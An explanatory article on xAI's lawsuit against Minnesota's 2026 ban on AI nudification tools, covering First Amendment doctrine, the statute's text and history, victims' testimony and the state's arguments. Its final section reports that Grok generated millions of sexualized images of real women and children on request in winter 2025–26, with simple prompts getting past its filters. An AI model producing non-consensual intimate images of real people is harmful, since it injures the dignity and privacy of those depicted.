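# xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" apps

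## The dispute and the legal terms it turns on

*X.AI LLC v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law against "nudify" tools, software that turns an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic fake nude. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to enact a ban on such tools. In July xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law took effect on August 1 and stayed in force for two months while the trial judge repeatedly refused to block it. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction pending appeal, which blocks a law while a higher court reviews a ruling, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). No news outlet had reported a later decision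 by early December 2026, so the law remains on hold.

The appeals court's order gives little indication of who will win. CBS Minnesota described it as a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order's scope is also slightly uncertain. News reports describe the whole law as paused, but xAI had asked the trial court only to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI, according to trial judge Donovan W. Frank's *Order* (2026). If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota can still enforce the law against other companies' nudify apps.

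### From specialist software to a typed request

Nudification means using software to make a realistic image or video of a real person that shows an intimate body part the original picture did not show. The subject may never have posed undressed for anyone. The term excludes cartoons and images of invented people. It also excludes "revenge porn" in its usual sense, which is a genuine intimate picture that someone shares without the subject's consent.

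Faking a nude picture of someone by hand takes practice with an editing program such as Photoshop, and the Minnesota law exempts tools that demand substantial human skill. Dedicated nudify websites and apps require only that the user supply a photograph. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's fullest statement of its case, cites RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, which told legislators that sixteen nudify websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 and that nudify apps had more than 24 million users in a single month. These figures indicate a large demand, but they do not measure the number of victims, and the brief does not explain how the visits and users were counted.

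General image generators then brought the same ability into products that people use for other purposes. These programs make pictures from typed descriptions, and many can also edit uploaded photographs. xAI's version is Grok Imagine, whose uses, xAI says, include restoring old family photographs and drawing colouring pages. It can also make the person in a photograph appear undressed unless the company's filters catch the request. In its complaint, xAI describes a product made "so that anyone can use it", with results in seconds, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office has emphasized that sentence. Lawmakers also had a recent example in the wave of sexualized images that users made with Grok's editing feature on the social media site X.

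The change in the software explains why there is a serious lawsuit. The maker of an app that only undresses people would struggle to present itself as a defender of free expression. A general image generator has many lawful uses, and a ban on one thing it can do makes the company responsible for what its users request. xAI forbids its users to nudify real people and told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against it, MPR News reported. The company objects to being liable for the images that get through anyway, and to the ban's effect on lawful images, which it says would also be covered.

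### The parties, the courts and the dates

xAI makes the chatbot Grok as well as Grok Imagine, and its fortunes are bound up with two other Musk companies. Musk owns X, formerly Twitter, where many people use Grok. SpaceX, the rocket company, now counts xAI's products as its own: the filing for its public share offering listed misuse of "our AI technologies" among the risks to investors. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the passage as an admission by xAI, and adds that SpaceX has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits, those over Grok's images among them. X has a separate case against Minnesota, over a state law on the use of deepfakes to influence elections, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* notes. The two suits are easy to confuse, since both attack a Minnesota law on AI-made images and both name the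 same defendant.

That defendant is Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general. xAI sued him in his official capacity, meaning it seeks an order binding his office and makes no claim against him personally. Ellison defeated the Republican Ron Schutz to win reelection on November 3, according to *Minnesota elections* (Wermus, 2026), so he remains in charge of defending the law, which he has promised to keep doing. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

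Judge Frank is hearing the case in the federal trial court in St. Paul, the US District Court for Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit hears appeals from his rulings, and its interpretation of the Constitution binds federal trial judges in Minnesota and six other states.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7 | The governor signs the law |
| July 27 | xAI sues |
| July 29 | xAI asks for a temporary restraining order |
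| July 31 | Judge Frank refuses the temporary restraining order |
| August 1 | The law takes effect |
| September 4 | Judge Frank refuses a preliminary injunction |
| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit grants an injunction pending appeal |

The entries from July 29 onward concern whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case goes on. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency order that preserves the current situation until a court can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction lasts until the lawsuit is decided. To get either, xAI had to show irreparable harm, an injury that money paid later could not make good. A judge who finds no such harm can refuse the order without ruling on the constitutional question, as Frank did in September. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*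 (2026), and the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* adds that he did not discuss how likely xAI was to win. He then declined to block enforcement during the appeal, as Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026), and xAI took the same request to the Eighth Circuit. The appeals court gave no reasons for its decision, so no judge has yet said in this case whether Minnesota's law is constitutional.

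Minnesota has also asked Frank to dismiss the suit. He put that motion on hold on September 1, according to AI Challenge Watch. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota out of concern about fines.

### The First Amendment vocabulary

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts count photographs, films and drawings as speech. The government may still regulate speech if it has a strong enough reason. How strong the reason must be depends mostly on the kind of law.

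A content-based law restricts speech because of what it communicates, such as a town's ban on lawn signs about elections but not garage sales. A limit on how loudly anyone may play music in a park is content-neutral because it treats a protest song and a lullaby alike. The distinction can be unclear. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), on which Minnesota relies, the Supreme Court accepted as neutral a rule that treated billboards differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. The Court did not think the rule was content-based just because someone had to read the billboard to apply it.

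Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made cable operators fully block channels showing mainly sexual content or confine them to certain hours, because households could already ask the operator to block a channel, which burdened less speech. A less restrictive alternative counts against a law only if it would work at least as well as the law. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, though the Court has said that some do.

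Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The government needs only a substantial interest, but the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. New York City once required musicians at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician, in order to limit noise. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) without requiring the city to prove that no less restrictive measure would have worked.

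xAI argues for strict scrutiny. Minnesota argues for the intermediate kind and says that its law would pass either. The state's reason for acting is hardly in dispute, but the sides do not describe it in quite the same way. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that xAI concedes a compelling interest. The words it quotes from xAI's brief are narrower: "a legitimate interest in prohibiting the dissemination" of such images without consent. Frank used a broader formula in September. In the passage that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reprints, he wrote that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing the generation of the images. The difference may come to matter, because the Minnesota law applies when a tool makes an image, whether or not anyone shares it afterwards.

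Challengers also have to choose how much of a law to attack. If a city bans all demonstrations outside its courthouse and police arrest a woman standing there with a placard, she can bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the city may not use the ban against a lone, silent protester. If she wins, the ban still applies to crowds. In a facial challenge, she would ask the court to strike down the ban for everyone. xAI sued before Minnesota had enforced the law against it, so there is no fine or picture for a judge to examine. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that this rules out any as-applied claim and leaves xAI with a facial one, which the Supreme Court called "hard to win" in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

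Overbreadth makes a facial challenge somewhat easier in speech cases. In other cases, a challenger must usually show that a law has no valid application. Under the overbreadth rule, courts strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a ban on depictions of animal cruelty. Congress had passed the ban chiefly to stop videos in which people kill small animals for the sexual gratification of viewers, but its wording also covered ordinary hunting videos. The rule is meant to protect people who would keep quiet rather than risk a penalty, so it also lets a challenger rely on the rights of others who are not in court. xAI wants to rely on its users' rights in this way. Minnesota replies that xAI bans nudification and has sued its own users over it, so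 it is those users' opponent and cannot speak for them.

Some speech has no First Amendment protection, which strengthens Minnesota's side of that comparison. One unprotected category is obscenity, which *Miller v. California* (1973) defines as patently offensive sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone is not obscene, so a nude photograph in a gallery does not qualify, though a hard-core film with no other purpose can. Child pornography is also unprotected. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) let the state punish the sale of films of children in sexual acts without proving them obscene, because making the films abuses the children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to images that involve no real child. That limit gives xAI little help with pictures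 of minors, because nudification always starts from a real person.

Realistic fake nudes of adults are a harder legal question because many will be neither obscene nor child pornography. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the First Amendment doesn't protect non-consensual sexual images either, citing the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *Casillas* (2020). That reading is a stretch, because the court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images under strict scrutiny. The decision is good evidence that such a law can survive that test, but it gives little support to the claim that the images are unprotected. Minnesota's position is still stronger than that of a state that regulates political speech. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said that a law on AI-made intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's restrictions on deceptive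 election material, which a court had largely blocked.

### Where the two sides part

The parties disagree first about which images the law covers, which matters because the overbreadth claim is stronger if the ban covers more lawful images. The law's list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast, so xAI says it covers pictures without nudity, as well as satire such as a male politician drawn as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says the harm is in exposing what a person chose to cover, and that parody is safe because no reasonable viewer would think it was real.

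xAI and Minnesota also disagree about whether the law regulates speech or a tool. xAI calls it a content-based ban because whether it applies depends on what a picture shows. Minnesota compares the nudifying function to a lock pick, which the state may ban without taking any view of what people read after using one to get into a bookstore. If Minnesota is right, strict scrutiny does not apply, and xAI may have no First Amendment claim of its own.

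The parties also disagree about whether a narrower law would be enough. xAI points to statutes that already address sharing such images, including Minnesota's deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. It also objects that the ban makes a company liable even if the company prohibits nudification and enforces that rule. Minnesota responds that the older laws help only after someone has found the image, that more than half of victims do not know who made it, and that the injury happens when the software produces it.

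## What the Minnesota law forbids and how it was passed

Much of the lawsuit concerns a few phrases in a short statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72*, which adds section 325E.91 to the state's commerce laws. The statute applies to people who run or advertise nudification tools, and a person who only uses such a tool does not violate it. News coverage has sometimes been inaccurate on this point. For example, FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026) described a ban on using a website or app to nudify a picture.

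In a hypothetical example of how the section works, a woman in Duluth posts a photo of herself in a winter coat. A man she knows uploads it to a website whose only function is to digitally undress people in photos, and within a minute he has a convincing picture of her with bare breasts.

### The definitions

The law protects any "identifiable individual". A person counts as identifiable if she or anyone else can recognise her in the picture, or if personal information appears with it. The Duluth woman is identifiable by her face, but a picture without a face could still qualify if the man put her name in the caption.

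Under the law's definition of "nudify", an altered image must show an intimate part that the original did not, and must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the individual pictured. "Intimate part" means the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast. If a website turns a photo of a woman in a coat into a realistic picture showing her breasts, it has nudified her. The law would not apply to a picture of her head pasted onto a cartoon body, because no reasonable person would believe the body was hers.

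The definition applies regardless of consent, the user's purpose, or what he does with the picture afterwards. The website's owner would be just as liable if the user deleted the picture without showing it to anyone, or if the woman in it had asked him to make it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office does not claim that the law exempts consenting adults, but responds that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can pose for one.

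### The duties and the exemption

The law bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image. It also bars them from nudifying an image on a user's behalf, which covers a business that receives a photograph from a customer and sends back a nudified version.

The owner of the Duluth website has plainly broken the rule, because undressing people is all the site does. The word "allow" is harder to apply to a general image generator whose filters a user has bypassed. A court could decide that a company allows only what it tolerates. But the statute does not define "allow", does not require the owner to know about the image, and makes no exception for owners who took precautions. xAI therefore reads the statute as imposing strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a result regardless of what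 it knew or did to prevent it.

The advertising ban applies to everyone, including people with no stake in the service. A marketing firm that promoted the Duluth website would violate it, and so would an influencer paid to recommend the site. The ban covers promotion of any service that "performs the actions" the law forbids. Read literally, that could include an image generator that undresses people when its filters fail, so even an advertisement for the generator's colouring pages might be unlawful. A judge would have good reason to avoid that reading, since it would outlaw truthful advertising for a product's lawful uses.

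The prohibitions do not apply to a tool that requires "technical skill" of its user. The statute defines this as a substantial application of the person's own technological or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the result. A conventional photo editor should qualify, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office names Photoshop as something people may still use. The exemption depends on the skill the tool requires, so the Duluth website would not qualify even if a professional retoucher used it, because it needs only a photograph and a click. xAI might argue that writing a good prompt also takes skill, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own description of Grok Imagine as a product for anyone. Professional editing programs with automatic features could be harder to classify, because a single feature that easily produces nude images might disqualify the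 whole program.

### Damages and penalties

The Duluth woman can sue the website's owner. If her lost wages, therapy bills and distress come to $20,000, the court may award up to three times that amount, or $60,000, as compensation. It may also add punitive damages to punish the owner, and order the owner to stop and to pay her legal fees. This section gives her no claim against the man who uploaded her photograph. The remedy therefore suits a victim who cannot find out who made her picture, provided she can identify the service that produced it.

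She can sue in Minnesota instead of the owner's home state because a Minnesota court has jurisdiction if either side lives in the state, and she may file in her home county. She may still collect nothing, because the US Constitution separately limits a state court's power over a company with no ties to the state, and an anonymous operator abroad may ignore the judgment.

The attorney general can bring a separate case under section 8.31, Minnesota's general statute on unlawful business practices. A court may then impose a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The owner could face a penalty of that size for one picture of the Duluth woman. If the man ran photographs of 80 women through the site, the maximum penalty would be at least $40 million. The section contains no guidance on setting a penalty below the maximum, so a company with millions of users would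 find it hard to estimate its risk.

Some reports have misstated the $500,000 maximum as a minimum. FOX 9 wrote that the law allows lawsuits for damages of "at least $500,000" for each unlawful access, which also confuses a penalty owed to the state with damages owed to a victim. The mistake probably comes from the bill as introduced, which set a penalty of "not less than" $500,000, as Senate counsel Premo (2025) recorded in *S.F. No. 1119*. Senators had changed this to a maximum by April 2025, and the House followed in 2026. But *Nudification technology*, a House staff summary by Pampuch (2026) dated March 10, 2026, still gave the old minimum, although the text it summarised set a maximum.

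The penalties pay for services to crime victims. Chapter 72 sent the money to the state's general fund and then, each July, to grants for organisations that help victims of sexual assault, domestic violence, child abuse and other crimes. Under Chapter 124, another law from the same session, the penalties instead go into the state's victims of crime account, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the House's official summary of the act. Neither law gives the Duluth woman a right to a share, so she must bring her own lawsuit to recover her losses.

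### What Section 230 may take away

The last clause before the effective date leaves unchanged Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's material. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a social network, the person defamed can sue the user but generally not the network. Courts may not treat the network as the publisher of information someone else provided, and states may not impose liability that conflicts with this rule.

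The shield does not cover information that the service itself is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court in California applied this limit to a site that matched people with housemates. The court held that the site had no protection for the questions about sex and sexual orientation that it wrote and required users to answer, but was protected for whatever users chose to type into an open comment box.

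Minnesota cannot override a federal statute, so Section 230 would apply even if legislators had left the clause out. The clause mainly gives judges a reason to choose the reading that fits federal law when the Minnesota law can be read two ways.

How much of the law survives for user-made images depends on who creates a fake nude. A company can argue that the user does, because the user supplies the photograph and asks for the result. But the company's software produces the false body, which is what makes the picture unlawful. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, that should make the company at least partly responsible for creating the image, which would leave the core of the Minnesota law intact. The case against the Duluth website is even stronger because its owner designed it to produce only fake nudes.

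Section 230 probably limits the Minnesota law more for platforms that only carry other companies' material. A social network that displays a nudify company's advertisement could invoke Section 230's usual protection for third-party content, and so could an app store that shows such a company's description of its product. The advertising ban may therefore work against the companies that place advertisements but do little about the platforms that display them.

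Minnesota's First Amendment argument weakens its position on Section 230. To show that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that users create the images and that Grok Imagine only helps them do it. A judge who agreed would have accepted part of a Section 230 defence, namely that someone other than xAI provided the images. xAI has the opposite problem, because presenting the images as its own expression undermines its claim that someone else provided them.

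### The women whose case prompted the bill

In June 2024 Molly Kelley learned that a man she knew had used family photographs from social media to make realistic sexual images and videos of her. She said in Brookings Register's *Minnesota considers blocking nudify apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025) that he had targeted about 80 other women, most of them in Minnesota. Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley were among them.

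Hurley took the images of herself to her local police and the FBI, and told legislators that under existing law "there is no path to justice for us". The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act had made it a crime in 2025 to publish such images without consent, but she objected that it still let people create them, according to the Minnesota House's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. The women proposed targeting the companies whose software had made the images.

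Senator Erin Maye Quade, of Minnesota's Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), introduced the Senate bill, SF 1119, on February 6, 2025. The Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025) lists Senators Lucero, Fateh, Duckworth and Wiklund as co-authors, two of them Republicans and two from the DFL. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create ‘deepfake’ porn videos* (2025) reported that Kelley and Hurley joined Maye Quade at a news conference on February 24. Two days later, Representative Zack Stephenson introduced the companion bill, HF 1606, in the House.

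The Senate's judiciary committee amended the bill on March 28, 2025, and sent it to the commerce committee, which set it aside on April 3, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2025). The bill did not leave the commerce committee until April 2026. The official history in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* shows no Senate vote to pass the bill in 2025, although FOX 9's *Nudificaton ban* reported a year later that the Senate had passed a ban in 2025.

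Representative Jess Hanson, also of the DFL, became the House bill's chief author on February 17, 2026. Two days later, Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley testified before the House commerce committee. Kelley said the man had been her husband's best friend for 20 years. She was six months pregnant when she found out, and her doctors worried about her health. She told the committee that a 12-year-old could make a fake of a classmate in the time it takes to walk between classes. Guistolise said she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks and would have to tell future employers about the pictures. Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped find and notify the other women.

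Much of the harm the three women described came from learning that the pictures existed and not knowing who else had them. That fits a law that applies before anyone shares an image. Their testimony could not show how common such cases are, because the same man had harmed all three. The committee had written material on that question, including material on the federal prosecution of a Minnesota school district employee who had made sexual images from photographs of children in his care.

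The committee ran out of time to discuss the bill and postponed its decision to March 10, when it approved an amended version. At the House judiciary committee's hearing on March 26, RAINN submitted further written evidence describing nudify services that advertise on mainstream social media and promise customers they can undress any girl they want.

### How the wording changed

The enacted law differs considerably from the two-page bill of 2025.

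| Provision | House bill as introduced, 2025 | Law as enacted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intimate part" | Definition from section 604.32 | Definition from section 609.341 |
| "Nudify" | A newly revealed intimate part *or* a realistic depiction | A newly shown intimate part *and* a realistic depiction |
| Who may sue | An individual injured by a violation | The individual in the picture |
| State penalty | At least $500,000 | At most $500,000 |
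| Advertising | No rule | Banned |
| Tools that require skill | Covered | Exempt |
| Section 230 | No clause | Left unchanged |

Most of these changes narrowed or softened the bill, although the advertising ban extended it to people who own no nudification tool. The Minnesota House's *H.F. No. 1606* (2025) joined the two halves of its nudification test with "or", so meeting either half was enough and an obviously fake alteration would have counted. The law joins them with "and", which limits it to pictures that could fool somebody.

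The new definition of "intimate part" also widened the bill. Section 604.32 belongs to Minnesota's civil law on sexual deepfakes. In the Minnesota Legislature's text, the neighbouring section on private sexual images, 604.30, lists only the genitals, pubic area, anus and, for a woman, the nipple. Section 609.341 comes from the criminal law on sexual assault, which covers unwanted touching, so it adds the inner thigh, the groin, the buttocks and the rest of the breast. The bill applied this list to pictures, which gave xAI its argument about images without nudity. The change first appears in a Minnesota Senate amendment of February 19, 2025. Neither the amendment nor the committee's minutes include a reason for it.

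Legislators also changed their minds about whether to single out artificial intelligence. The Minnesota House's draft of February 18, 2026 covered only intimate parts that AI or another automated process had created "without substantial human intervention". It also added the advertising ban and the Section 230 clause. Eight days later, the Minnesota House's next draft (2026) replaced the reference to AI with the technical-skill exemption. Hanson told FOX 9 that the aim was to "respect art and the First Amendment". Kelley, who supported the exemption's logic, said the ban should cover instantaneous nudification "without human involvement".

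As a result, the law does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes it as a ban on AI-based nudification, and AI tools are its main target, but the text would cover any automatic method. One advantage is that no company can escape the law by arguing that its software is not really AI. However, the law's reach depends on how much skill is "substantial", which the statute does not define.

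The last substantive change came from the judiciary committee. Earlier versions used the phrase "identifiable individual" without defining it, and the Minnesota House's *H.F. No. 1606* (2026) added the definition that is now law.

### The votes

The House passed the bill on April 23 by 132 votes to 1. Drew Roach, a first-term Republican from Farmington, cast the only vote against it. Roach called the images "disgusting" and "vile" and said their victims deserved justice, according to the Minnesota House's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*. But he objected that the bill attacked "a software, a manufacturer" when the state should pursue the people who make the pictures. He also pointed out that the bill would not stop anyone who could nudify an image without such a service.

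He was right about that gap, which is an intended result of the technical-skill exemption. In response to his main point, Hanson said that the state does pursue offenders but that "the law is not strong enough to catch a lot of them". Hurley went to the police and the FBI without success, which supports Hanson's claim.

The other dispute in the debate was over an amendment from Representative Ben Bakeberg, a Republican, to require age checks on websites where at least a third of the content is harmful to minors. The amendment had little to do with nudification. Hanson said it muddied the bill, and the House rejected it along party lines. The House's account of the debate doesn't mention anyone raising the First Amendment, which was the whole basis of xAI's lawsuit three months later.

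The Senate passed the House's version 65-0 on April 29, according to The Machine Herald's *Minnesota Senate Passes HF 1606 65-0* (2026), an AI-written news report. Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on May 7.

Three days before the signing, the House received a bill closer to what Roach had wanted. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026) would have made it a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intentionally nudify a picture of someone while knowing or having reason to know that the person did not consent. It did not become law that session. Its wording shows how legislators might have written intent and consent into section 325E.91, although both chambers had voted on that section before the House received the bill.

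After the Senate vote, Maye Quade said that Minnesota had "led the nation". PetaPixel's *Minnesota Passes Landmark Bill to Ban AI Nudification Apps* (2026) said more specifically that Minnesota would be the first state to ban nudification technology in order to prevent the creation of these images. Minnesota and Congress already had laws against sharing sexual deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *Who is Drew Roach?* (2026) reported that a court in Amsterdam had already put a legal duty on a toolmaker by banning Grok from generating non-consensual nude images, with fines of up to ten million euros. That order concerned one company's product, while Minnesota's law applies to every service that makes nudification easy.

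## Minnesota's case: stop the images where they are made

Suppose the man in Duluth keeps the fake nude on his phone and never shows it to anyone, and the woman in it never learns of it. The website has still broken Minnesota's law, so the state has to explain what harm the law prevents in a case like hers. Minnesota answers that the injury happened when the software produced the picture, and that only the company running the software could reliably have prevented it.

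### Whether an unseen picture injures anyone

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes nudification as an injury to dignity and privacy because it overrides a person's decision about which parts of her body to show, whether or not she finds out. In this view, the harm begins before anyone shares the image, and sharing adds to it. Ellison took the same position in September, when he said that in defending the law he was defending "the dignity of the people of Minnesota". But that day his office mistakenly described the law as a ban on "the publication of AI-nudified images". The mistake is awkward for the state because the law has no rule about publication.

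The state's more modest argument is that an online service has already shared a fake nude when it sends the picture to the user who asked for it, because someone other than the subject then has it. This argument works well against the Duluth website. The statute also covers programs that people download and run on their own computers, where the argument is weaker because no company handles the picture.

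xAI replies that the state's interest in images that someone makes and shares is different from its interest in images that someone only makes, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The implication is that the second interest is weaker. There is some support for this in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films. The Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish him for having them there, though it could still punish people who sold them. More recently, a US appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child abuse images, according to a headline in YAC News' *Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok on real child rape media* (2026). That ruling would help xAI only if its reasoning extends to pictures of real people, since the injury Minnesota describes needs a real person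 to suffer it.

Other decisions favour Minnesota. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for keeping child pornography at home, because the aim was to protect the children in the pictures, not to control what viewers thought. The Eighth Circuit considered a case closer to nudification in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Anderson had put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex. The court did not treat the image as wholly unprotected, since no child had taken part in a sexual act, but it upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny because the picture harmed a real child. Anderson had sent the picture to the girl, so the court did not have to decide whether making it would have been enough to convict him.

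Hidden cameras may be a better comparison for the state than any of these cases. A man who secretly films a neighbour in her bathroom commits a crime in most states, and most people would say he has wronged her, even if he never shows anyone the recording and she never finds out. The comparison is imperfect because the camera records her actual body, while the software invents one. But the statute covers only fakes realistic enough that a viewer would think the body was hers, which makes the two cases more alike.

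The statute fits the dignity argument poorly in two ways. It exempts the software a skilled retoucher would use to make the same fake by hand, even though the woman would suffer the same loss of dignity. It also applies when the woman asked for the picture herself and so suffers no such loss. Minnesota can fairly respond that legislators may begin with the tools that cause the most trouble, but that defence rests on the number of images rather than on the harm each one does.

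The state has a stronger argument if it treats making an image as dangerous because of what usually follows. Sending an image from a phone to a group chat takes one tap, and RAINN told legislators that such pictures spread fast and become nearly impossible to remove. RAINN also relayed the account of Mallory Jones. A man turned her Instagram photos into fake nudes and posted them under her name to several pornography sites, where each drew hundreds of thousands of views. She did not find out for more than seven months.

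Courts are wary of this kind of reasoning about speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that images of invented children could be banned because they might encourage abuse later. Minnesota's argument is stronger because the act the state fears is the sharing of the same picture, with the same victim. But this makes preventing sharing the state's real aim, so xAI can ask why Minnesota does not simply punish sharing.

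### Why Minnesota regulates the toolmaker

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that punishing the person who shares an image often fails. A removal law works only if someone finds the image and the platform has a working process for taking it down. A criminal law works only if police can identify the offender and the offender is within the state's reach. More than half of victims do not know who the offender is, according to RAINN. The office compares dealing with images after they spread to putting out buckets in a flooding room while the leak continues.

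The number of possible offenders is also very large. The office points out that a user of Grok Imagine needs no money, no special software and no presence in the United States. Some users of nudify apps are children. Material before the House commerce committee described boys in several states who had turned photographs of classmates at events such as proms into explicit fakes, then passed them around in the lunchroom or on the school bus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes reports from schools of students using nudify apps on their peers, mostly girls. Prosecuting children one at a time is a poor way to stop this, and few legislators would want to try.

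Minnesota relies on *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005) to show that the law has already accepted almost the same reasoning that the state applies to nudify tools. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of what users copied was music and films they had no right to copy. Film studios and record companies could not sue millions of individuals, so they sued Grokster and StreamCast. The Supreme Court acknowledged that when so many people misuse a product, going after its distributor may be "the only practical alternative".

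The Court's rule is much narrower than that sentence. It made a distributor liable if the distributor promoted its product as a means of infringing copyright, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. There was plenty of such evidence, including that both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had already stopped, and that neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. But the Court said that failing to filter would not be enough by itself if the product also had substantial lawful uses. It also left in place its 1984 decision protecting the makers of video recorders, which people could use to copy films illegally or to record a programme for later.

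A dedicated nudify site would probably lose under the *Grokster* rule, because many such sites advertise that they undress women. xAI would have a better defence because it forbids nudification and tries to block it. A victim's lawyer would point to xAI's marketing of a "Spicy" mode and to Musk's posts during the surge of images described below, which might persuade a jury. The Minnesota law applies whether or not the toolmaker encouraged the use.

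Minnesota may still go further than *Grokster*. The Court was developing a rule of copyright law, and a legislature can write a stricter rule for a different harm. The case supports the state's practical point, but the Court did not decide how strict a rule the First Amendment would let a state write.

The practical point also has limits. Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley all knew who had made their pictures. No law covered what he had done, but a law against making such pictures would have, without reaching the toolmaker. xAI's figures also suggest that police can find some offenders. The company told the court that it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and that 244 arrests had followed. Police work takes time and many users live abroad, but about one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts still fits Minnesota's view better than xAI's.

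The toolmaker is also not always the easiest party to reach. An anonymous company overseas may ignore a Minnesota court, while Apple and Google, which distribute many of these apps, would not. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that in January 2026, 28 women's groups and other advocacy organisations asked the two companies to act against X and Grok. Both companies' policies prohibit nudifying apps, and they had removed similar apps from other developers, but they kept Grok in their stores. Minnesota's argument is therefore stronger against a large, identifiable American company such as xAI than against hidden operators whose only business is nudification.

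### The Grok episode of winter 2025–26

Grok is a large example that supports Minnesota's claim about scale. A user on X could reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok's public account and ask it to alter the picture. Grok would post the result publicly, often where the person in the photograph would see it. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that users had been making sexual fakes of real people this way since summer 2025.

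Demand for Grok's images jumped at the end of December, after Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any posted image with one click. On December 31 he shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The chatbot's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to strip women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" to the account on January 5.

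AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, a study of 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, found that simple, direct requests were enough. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men, and about 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts. The share of replies is the best available evidence about consent. It suggests that few people were altering photographs of themselves, although a reply can also concern a picture of a film star or a cartoon.

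The episode differed from earlier deepfake scandals mainly in its size and openness. Conger and colleagues compared it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. X produced that many images in a few hours, though the totals are not strictly comparable because videos take more effort than still pictures.

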